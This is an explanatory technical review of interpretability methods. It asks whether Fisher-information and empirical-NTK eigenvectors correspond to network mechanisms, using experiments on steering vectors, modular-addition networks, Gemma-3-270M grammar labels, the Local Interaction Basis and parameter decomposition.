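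The experiments used three models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The steep part, which spans 15 of the 3,584 or 4,096 available directions, made up 1–5% of the steering vector's squared length. Fifteen random directions would hold about 0.4% on average. When the steep part is 5%, removing it shortens the vector by 2.5%, and the result has a cosine of √0.95 ≈ 0.975 with the original. Removing the steep part barely changed the vector's effect on the first generated token.

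Azizi and colleagues also tested longer answers, letting the models write 80 to 150 tokens and scoring the results with automatic classifiers. The vector with the top directions removed did better than the original in all 25 combinations of model, layer and task that they tried. For one layer of Mistral-7B, the positive-sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97. In one case, the original vector weakened the behaviour it should have strengthened, and deleting a single direction produced most of the gain. Deleting more directions wasn't always better. On a task about disagreeing honestly with a user's misconceptions, Llama-3.1-8B did best with five directions removed and worse with 25.

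The results for one token and a hundred probably differ because each generated token becomes part of the next input, so small disturbances can build up. At a high steering strength, the original vector moved Llama's predictions about 19 nats away from the unsteered ones. Azizi and colleagues attribute essentially all of this divergence to the steep part of the vector, because steering along that part alone produced a similar divergence. But removing the steep part still left a quarter to a third of the original divergence. The divergences from the two parts needn't sum to the original, because effects this large are far outside the range where a quadratic formula applies.

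The claim that the steep directions work *against* the intended behaviour is weaker than it sounds. When Azizi and colleagues steered only along the steep part, the undesired word was more likely than the desired one on 53–100% of inputs, compared with 60–86% for random directions in most conditions. The measure compares the two words only after steering, so it can be high because the model already preferred the undesired word. The improvement in longer answers is more convincing evidence.

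The 15 steepest directions had little overlap with the 15 directions in which activations vary most, about as little as two random sets would have. So ordinary principal component analysis would have missed the directions that were subtracted.

These results don't show whether the model computes with the steep directions. The steering vector came from outside the model, and the original activations kept their components along every direction. If the model does use the steep directions, even a small unwanted addition along them could disrupt precise information. If it doesn't, the same addition could still cause a change that never happens in normal operation. Either way, we would expect the steering vector to work better without its steep part.

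### What an intact prediction can mean

Suppose someone runs the missing test, deleting the top 50 eigenvectors of a layer, and almost every prediction stays the same. That result would have at least three possible explanations, so it wouldn't by itself show that the network doesn't compute with these directions.

The deleted components may have been small. In the two-weight logistic model, the component along the top eigenvector is exactly zero, and the output depends only on the sum of the inputs because that component is zero. One could say that the model relies on this direction by having no component along it, and a test that sets components to zero can't detect that kind of reliance.

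If removing a direction does little damage, another part of the network may have taken over its function. Gong and colleagues found that deleting three attention heads of GPT-2-small together with their eight backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from deleting each head alone. They also proved that a perfectly dormant backup can look the same as a useless component in every measurement on the intact model, including its activation, its derivatives and the effect of deleting it alone. The Fisher is built from such derivatives, so it can also fail to reveal a backup.

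For example, a model with two paths might output the larger of w₁x and w₂x, with w₁ = 3, w₂ = 2.9, x always equal to 1 and noise of variance 1. Only the first path affects the output, so the top eigenvector lies along w₁ with an eigenvalue of 1, and w₂ has an eigenvalue of 0. The formula predicts that deleting w₁ will raise the loss by 4.5 nats. The true increase is 0.005 nats, because the output falls only from 3 to 2.9. Deleting both weights does raise the loss by 4.5 nats. A removal test would therefore suggest that the first path hardly matters, even though it alone determines the intact model's output.

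Finally, the network may not use the direction on the test inputs. Because the Fisher is an average over inputs, a direction can rank highly when a small minority of them are extremely sensitive to it, and removing it won't affect the rest. The direction may also matter only for inputs that the researcher didn't include. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online publication on interpretability, describes the same difficulty in telling which of the connections that influence a single completion help the model in other contexts and which are noise that the model tolerates.

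### Controls for a removal test

A useful removal test would need controls that separate these explanations from one another.

The first is a random deletion of the same length. Choosing 50 random directions isn't enough. In a layer with 100,000 weights, they hold on average 0.05% of the squared length of w, so if w has length 10, they remove a piece of length about 0.22. The top 50 eigenvectors might remove a piece of length 1. To match it, one can use a direction that leans slightly towards the weights:

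v = (r/‖w‖) ŵ + √(1 − r²/‖w‖²) u

where ŵ is w scaled to unit length, u is a random unit vector perpendicular to w, and r is the length to remove. With r = 1 this is 0.1ŵ + 0.995u. The component of w along it is exactly 1, so deleting it shortens the weights by the same amount as deleting the eigenvectors.

For activations, the random directions should also resemble real activity. Daniel (2024) changed the activations of GPT-2-small along many kinds of direction. Sparse-autoencoder features all affected the output more than directions chosen uniformly at random. Compared with random directions that had the same covariance as real activations, some kinds of feature had a larger effect and others a smaller one. Daniel also found that steps which partly subtract the original activation do more harm than steps which don't. A deletion always subtracts part of the original activation, so a fair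 control has to subtract part of it too.

These tests also need to measure KL divergence alongside accuracy. If a two-class network's probability for the right answer falls from 99% to 51%, its accuracy is unchanged, but the divergence is 0.62 nats. The single-image deletions show a milder version of this problem. Deleting a photo's nine directions lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on new photos but only 0.2 on training photos, perhaps because the network was more confident on training photos, so its confidence could fall further without changing its answers.

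One can look for backups by repeating the analysis after the deletion. Gong and colleagues rank each remaining component by how much more deleting it matters once the main components are gone. The same idea would work for eigenvectors. One would delete the top directions, recompute the Fisher, and see which directions have become sensitive. In the two-path model, the eigenvalue of w₂ would rise from 0 to 1.

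Rare inputs need a separate test set because errors on them barely change overall accuracy. The 500 noise images made up about 1% of ResNet-20's training data, so the deletion that caused the network to lose a quarter of their labels would have lowered accuracy on the whole training set by only about 0.24 percentage points.

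## Comparing eigenvectors with mechanisms known in advance

The strongest claim about the top eigenvectors is that each one corresponds to a mechanism. Retention and removal tests can't settle this, because they test only whole subspaces. A researcher needs a list of the network's mechanisms obtained without using the Fisher, which nobody has for most networks. But some small networks learn an algorithm that researchers have worked out in full, and others perform artificial tasks made of separate parts, each of which should have its own mechanism. In these networks, researchers can compare the eigenvectors with the known or expected mechanisms.

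### From weight directions to patterns over inputs

A known algorithm describes what a network computes from its inputs, such as the cosine of an angle, whereas a Fisher eigenvector is a list of weight changes. The empirical neural tangent kernel (eNTK) makes the two comparable.

The eNTK is built from the gradients of each output on each input with respect to the weights. These gradients form the rows of a matrix G. With N inputs, C outputs and D weights, G has NC rows and D columns. Multiplying G by its transpose gives two square matrices, depending on the order. GᵀG has one row and column per weight. GGᵀ, which is the eNTK, has one row and column for each pairing of an input with an output, and its entries are inner products between gradients.

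For a regression model with fixed noise, GᵀG is the Fisher up to a constant. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the eNTK. Suppose u is a unit eigenvector of the eNTK, so that GGᵀu = λu. Multiplying both sides by Gᵀ gives

GᵀG (Gᵀu) = λ (Gᵀu)

so Gᵀu is an eigenvector of GᵀG with the same eigenvalue. Its length is √λ, which makes v = Gᵀu/√λ the unit eigenvector. In the other direction, u = Gv/√λ. Since Gv lists how fast each output changes on each input as the weights move along v, the partner u of a weight-space eigenvector is the pattern of changes that a small step along v produces across the data.

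These patterns depend less on the choice of weights than the directions do. In the abx model, for example, the balanced and unbalanced weights have different top eigenvectors, but both eigenvectors have the same partner. Rescaling can still change the ranking of the patterns, as it does in the model with two paths.

For classifiers and language models the link is less direct, because their Fisher has the factor diag p − ppᵀ in the middle. Multiplying each input's rows of G by the square root of that input's factor restores the link. In the two-weight logistic model, the gradients of the logit on inputs A and B are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The plain eNTK is twice the identity matrix, so its eigenvalues are equal and it has no single top eigenvector. After the weighting, and division by the number of inputs, the eigenvalues are 0.25 and 0.0452, as in the Fisher, and the top eigenvector is a change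 on B alone. An experiment on the plain eNTK of a classifier therefore tests a matrix that is closely related to the Fisher but does not account for how confident the network is.

Theory gives a reason to expect these patterns to mean something. In a very wide network whose weights barely move during training, the eNTK stays constant. Gradient descent on squared error, with learning rate η, then multiplies the remaining error along each eigenvector by 1 − ηλ at every step, where λ is its eigenvalue, so the network learns the patterns with large eigenvalues first. Ordinary networks don't train this way. Some researchers still conjecture that the eNTK at the end of training can give a good approximation to the function a network has learned, and Jennifer Lin's post *Finding features in neural networks with the empirical NTK* starts from this conjecture.

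### How a network can add on a clock

The best-understood test case is addition modulo a number p, which works like adding hours on a clock with p hours. On a clock with 29 hours, 20 + 15 = 6. A network receives two numbers, a and b, and scores every possible answer q from 0 to 28.

Trained networks often solve this by treating numbers as angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/29, and the network computes the cosine and sine of this angle. Such waves are called Fourier features. They take care of the wraparound, because adding 29 to a number turns the angle through whole circles. To get waves in a + b, the network can multiply waves in a by waves in b and rely on the identity

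2 cos A cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

It then scores each answer q by the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − q)/29) over the frequencies k it uses. Every term equals 1 when q is correct. With all 14 distinct frequencies, the correct answer scores 14 and every other answer scores −0.5. With only frequencies 1 and 12, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.38, so two frequencies are enough to identify the correct answer.

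### Fourier features in small networks

In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) looked for these waves among the top eigenvectors of the eNTK. The simpler of the two networks had one hidden layer of 512 units that squared their inputs. Squaring the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b produces a term containing the product of the two waves, which the algorithm needs. The network showed grokking, meaning that its accuracy on new examples rose suddenly from 0% to 100% some time after its accuracy on the training examples had reached 100%.

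Lin computed the eNTK of one output at a time. The eigenvalues formed two blocks of 56, with a sharp drop after each. A family of waves has a cosine and a sine at each of 14 frequencies, or 28 waves, so each block is the right size for two families. Lin scored the match between a block and a family by summing the squared inner products between the block's eigenvectors and the family's waves. The score is 28 if the block contains the whole family. The top block scored 27.54 for waves in a and also contained the waves in b. The next block scored 26.53 for waves in a + b and also contained the waves in a − b. Random vectors scored about 1.8.

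This is a very close match, and because the network trains on squared error, the complication with softmax doesn't arise. (The eNTK of one output corresponds to the Fisher of a network with only that output.) But the top block already matched the waves in a and b before training began. Lin traces this to the part of the eNTK that comes from the first layer's weights, which contains the inner product of the two inputs. The network receives each number as a list of 28 zeros and a single 1, so this inner product is zero unless the two inputs share a or share b. At random initial weights, the remaining entries of the matrix are all about equal. Shifting every a or every b by the same amount then leaves the matrix roughly unchanged, and waves are the eigenvectors of any matrix with that symmetry. The highest-ranked patterns in this network therefore reflect how the researcher encoded the data.

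Training did change the lower block, whose overlap with the waves in a + b was small at first and rose as the network learned, fastest at about epoch 75, when grokking began. This is better evidence that eigenvectors can reflect something learned. But the block also contains the waves in a − b, which the hidden layer produces as a by-product of squaring and which cancel out before they reach the answer. The part of the eNTK that comes from the second layer's weights consists of inner products between hidden activations, so a wave that is strong in the hidden layer can produce a top eigenvector whether or not the output uses it. A small change to the second layer's weights could bring a wave in a − b into the output, so the output is sensitive to that change even though the trained network computes its answers without the wave.

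Lin's other network was a one-layer transformer trained with cross-entropy. Such transformers use only a few frequencies, which vary with the random initial weights. In the run Lin reports in detail, the frequencies were 1 and 12. The eNTKs of different layers differed in size by orders of magnitude, so Lin analysed each weight matrix separately. The unembedding matrix converts the final activations into logits. A cosine and a sine at each of the two frequencies make four waves, so a perfect score in the table is 4.

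| Weight matrix | Eigenvectors | Waves in a added to waves in b | Waves in a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, value and output | first 5 | 3.86 | 0.12 |
| MLP input | first 5 | 3.89 | 0.05 |
| MLP output | first 5 | 3.90 | 0.02 |
| MLP output | next 4 | 0.02 | 3.94 |
| Unembedding | first 5 | 0.02 | 3.97 |
| Unembedding | next 4 | 3.92 | 0.00 |

Waves in a − b scored at most 0.04, and random vectors at most 0.16. The symmetry of the task can't explain this, because it doesn't favour frequencies 1 and 12 over the other twelve. Five eigenvectors contain the four relevant waves and, Lin suggests, a constant pattern, so they can contain almost nothing else. Runs from other initial weights gave similar results.

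However, the match may depend little on gradients. Lin shows that the eNTK for the unembedding matrix and a single output is the matrix of inner products between final activations. Its eigenvectors are therefore the principal components of those activations, computed without subtracting the mean, and the constant pattern probably comes from the mean. Almost the same is true of the MLP output matrix, with the MLP's hidden activations in place of the final ones. An ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) of this network's activations should therefore find much the same waves. Unlike Lin's eNTK, the Fisher would weight each input and output by the network's confidence.

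Both experiments match subspaces rather than individual eigenvectors. The waves within a block have similar eigenvalues, so a single eigenvector may be any mixture of them. A researcher who didn't already know about Fourier features would see 56 complicated patterns over pairs of numbers and would still have to work out that they are mixtures of simple waves.

### Grammar in a language model

Nobody has a complete algorithm for a pretrained language model, so Lin used grammatical labels as a partial answer key for Gemma-3-270M, a small Google model with 18 layers. Lin used 1,024 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each passage stopped just before a word, and an automatic tagger gave the model's predicted next word a label such as "noun" or "past tense".

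Lin approximated the top 25 eigenvectors of the eNTK for the MLP output matrix of each layer. Each eigenvector assigns a vector to every passage, but these vectors lay mostly along one shared direction, so Lin kept a single number per passage. Lin used half the passages to choose the best of the 450 eigenvectors from all layers for each label, and the other half to measure how well the chosen one separated passages with the label from those without it. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random passage with the label scores higher than a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, Lin selected from the top 25 principal components of each layer's activations in the same way.

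| Predicted next word | Best eNTK eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Pronoun | 0.803 | 0.752 |
| Determiner ("the", "my") | 0.758 | 0.717 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Past tense | 0.957 | 0.951 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The eNTK did better on 13 of 14 labels, and by 0.034 on average across all 14. The passages with the highest scores on some eigenvectors also had an obvious theme. For one eigenvector in layer 16, the top 20 passages all stopped where an infinitive should follow, as in "Lily started to".

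The advantage over PCA is small and may not come from the gradients. The eNTK of an MLP output matrix combines the gradients with the activations inside the MLP, whereas Lin ran PCA on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result. Running PCA on the activations inside the MLP would show how much of the advantage comes from the gradients.

A more serious limitation is that the labels describe the word the model is about to produce, and the best eigenvectors came from layers 12 to 16, late in the network. The top directions of image classifiers mostly reflect the possible answers, and parts of speech are groups of possible answers too. An eigenvector that separates nouns from other words may therefore show which kind of word comes next without showing how the model worked it out. Lin also stresses that all these results are correlations, because none of the experiments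 changed the model along an eigenvector to see what would happen.

The programme stopped being a priority in November 2026. Lin (2026), in *Progress Report*, still calls the alignment with Fourier features "striking", but had wanted to know whether it would generalize. The group used mean-field theory, which replaces a large number of interacting parts with their average effect on a typical part. *Mean field sequence* argues that a mean-field analysis of an infinitely wide network would have produced the modular-addition algorithm even if nobody had found it by studying trained networks. Lin's group hoped to learn whether, outside modular addition, a gap also opens in the eigenvalues once the network has learned a feature, and whether the eigenvectors also turn towards the feature as the network learns it. Neither follows from the definition of the eNTK. A researcher needs the gap to tell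 how many eigenvectors to examine, and has little reason to expect an eigenvector to match a feature unless the eigenvectors turn towards it.

### The Local Interaction Basis

An earlier method had also worked on modular addition and then struggled with language models. In 2024, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and several collaborators tested the new basis for activations that came out of the degeneracy programme described earlier. They named it the Local Interaction Basis. Its construction has two steps:

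1. Run PCA on a layer's activations and discard the directions in which they don't vary.
2. Collect the derivatives of the next layer's activations with respect to this layer's, rotate the basis to line up with their singular vectors, and discard the directions that have no effect on later computation.

The second step resembles an eigenvector analysis of the activation Fisher, but it measures effects on the next layer rather than on the final prediction. If the method works, each direction in one layer should interact with only a few directions in the next, and groups of strongly interacting directions should form recognizable modules.

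In a transformer trained on modular addition, a module-finding algorithm sorted the directions into groups corresponding to different Fourier frequencies, although Apollo Research says it picked its best example to show. The method also found sparser interactions in a small image classifier. It failed in language models, where interactions were only slightly sparser than with plain PCA in a million-weight model trained on TinyStories, and no sparser in GPT-2-small. The researchers found no modules or interpretable features in either model.

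When Apollo Research announced the results online, one commenter wondered whether saturation explained them. Another replied that averaging gradients along a whole path from a baseline, which should reduce this problem, had given similar results. The second commenter's best guess was superposition, meaning that language models represent more features than their activations have dimensions. Superposition requires directions that aren't perpendicular to one another, and Apollo Research had deliberately left it out to keep the theory simple. The Fisher matrix's eigenvectors are also restricted to perpendicular directions, as the discussion of the argument's fourth premise explained. Modular addition with a few frequencies doesn't test whether this restriction matters, because a hidden layer with 64 dimensions has more than enough dimensions for a few waves.

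### Defining mechanisms by deletion

Parameter decomposition is a rival approach that does not require directions to be perpendicular and defines mechanisms by what happens when one deletes them. Bushnaq and colleagues developed the version that uses the four conditions given earlier for a mechanism in weight space. Its results can differ from those of an eigenvector analysis because of how it enforces those conditions.

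The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one pattern in the layer's input and writes one pattern to its output. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A separate network learns to estimate how important each subcomponent is for every token, on a scale from 0 to 1. An estimate of 1 means the subcomponent has to stay, while 0 means that deleting it wholly or partly should not change the model's output on that token.

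During training, the method deletes many combinations of subcomponents it estimates to be unimportant and penalizes any resulting KL divergence from the original predictions. Some combinations are random, and others come from a search for the most damaging deletions, so the estimates have to remain accurate in the worst cases the search finds. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only deleted them together would classify them as unimportant. Deleting either one alone shifts the logit by 5, so the method counts both as important.

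Parameter decomposition makes large changes to the parameters and treats each input separately, so unlike the Fisher, it doesn't average away rare mechanisms or miss saturated ones. In small artificial models, it has recovered mechanisms that researchers knew in advance, including some in superposition. Real language models have no known set of correct mechanisms to compare against, and Bushnaq and colleagues add in a footnote that one would first have to accept that such networks have "ground truth" mechanisms at all.

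### Grouping subcomponents by Fisher similarity

A mechanism may need several subcomponents, often in different layers, so a final step sorts them into groups. To do this one needs a measure of which subcomponents belong together. Mayner, in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, a research note from Goodfire, kept the decompositions fixed and compared ten such measures. The most relevant ones are these:

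- **Joint activity** treats two subcomponents as similar if they tend to be important on the same inputs.
- **Fisher similarity** compares the directions in which they affect the output, using output gradients.
- **K-FAC similarity** also takes account of the weights' input side, so it is closer to the Fisher matrix of the weights.

Before running the experiment, Mayner named Fisher similarity as the main method and predicted that it would beat joint activity. The test used 20 published decompositions of small networks with one to three layers, in which the weights can be used to tell which subcomponents belong to the same mechanism. The grouping score, the adjusted Rand index, counts the pairs of subcomponents that the recovered and true groupings both put together or both keep apart, then rescales the count so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pair score,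 which doesn't require sorting subcomponents into groups, is the probability that two subcomponents of the same mechanism look more similar than two from different mechanisms. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Measure of similarity | Grouping score | Pair score |
|---|---|---|
| Joint activity | 0.99 | 0.997 |
| K-FAC | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| Random shuffle | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Fisher | −0.01 | 0.42 |

The prediction failed. Fisher similarity recovered the mechanisms no better than a random shuffle, while joint activity recovered them almost perfectly. K-FAC had a high pair score but lost most of that information in forming groups. Its average also combines very different scores for the two kinds of decomposition: 0.80 on the five networks that Mayner decomposed with worst-case deletions, and about 0.06 on the 15 decomposed with random deletions alone.

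The comparison somewhat favored joint activity, because Bushnaq and colleagues introduce mechanisms as sets of parameters that many inputs use together, which is close to what joint activity measures. But Mayner took the correct grouping from the weights, not from the activity, so the result isn't true by definition.

Mayner tested Fisher similarity between pieces of the network that another method had already found. He didn't compute the top eigenvectors of the Fisher or compare them with the mechanisms, so the score of −0.01 doesn't refute the claim that they match. The result does show that knowing how a piece affects the output may not be enough to tell which mechanism it belongs to, because a mechanism also has a trigger, the inputs that activate it. For example, the mechanisms mentioned earlier that recognise dogs by their ears and by their fur may have the same effect on the output,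 in which case only their triggers distinguish them. Mayner confirmed this weakness in artificial cases where mechanisms had independent triggers but the same effect. In those cases, joint activity scored 0.48 higher than Fisher similarity on grouping.

Fisher similarity did better on a second collection, of 27 decompositions in which Mayner had planted the correct grouping. It scored 0.36, K-FAC scored 0.31, and joint activity scored about 0. In these decompositions, however, the learned importance values carried no useful information about the groups. A simplified version of joint activity, which records only whether each subcomponent is active, had a pair score of 0.47, below both chance and the 0.60 that Mayner had set as the minimum for a working baseline. So Fisher similarity contains some information about mechanisms and can help when activity is uninformative, but Mayner warns against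 concluding that it will work whenever joint activity fails.

### The same comparison in a language model

Mayner also used the 67-million-weight language model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed. Since nobody knows its true mechanisms, Mayner tested how well each grouping compresses the model. If the groups are good, switching off most of them on a given text changes the predictions very little. Mayner measured the KL divergence as more groups were active and took the area under the curve, so lower is better. The original plan required training and test texts from different documents, but the stored data didn't record where documents began and ended. Before computing any test results, Mayner therefore revised the plan to use separate text sequences for choosing the number of groups and for testing.

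With 1,024 groups, every alternative did worse than joint activity. The area was larger than for joint activity by 0.0109 for K-FAC and 0.0113 for Fisher similarity. For scale, the area on the validation texts averaged 0.0080 across joint activity, K-FAC and another gradient-based measure. A control that ignored the direction of each subcomponent's effect was worse than joint activity by only 0.0070, so if anything, adding the Fisher's information about direction made the grouping worse.

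Mayner then tested whether the groups matter for two specific behaviours, closing brackets and choosing the right possessive pronoun. This test included K-FAC but not plain Fisher similarity. One prompt was "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", with "her" as the target. Deleting the groups selected by joint activity lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2 nats, compared with 1.8 for the K-FAC groups. Switching on only the groups selected by joint activity closed 99.9% of the gap between everything off and everything on, while the K-FAC groups closed almost none of it. Across all the prompts for both behaviours, joint activity did clearly better than K-FAC on both measures.

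K-FAC did better on a third measure, since deleting its groups disturbed unrelated text less than deleting the groups from joint activity did. Joint activity may produce groups that are larger or that the model uses more widely, which would make them both more necessary for the target behaviour and more disruptive elsewhere. Some of its lead on these behaviours may therefore come from the size of its groups, and comparing groups of equal size would show how much.
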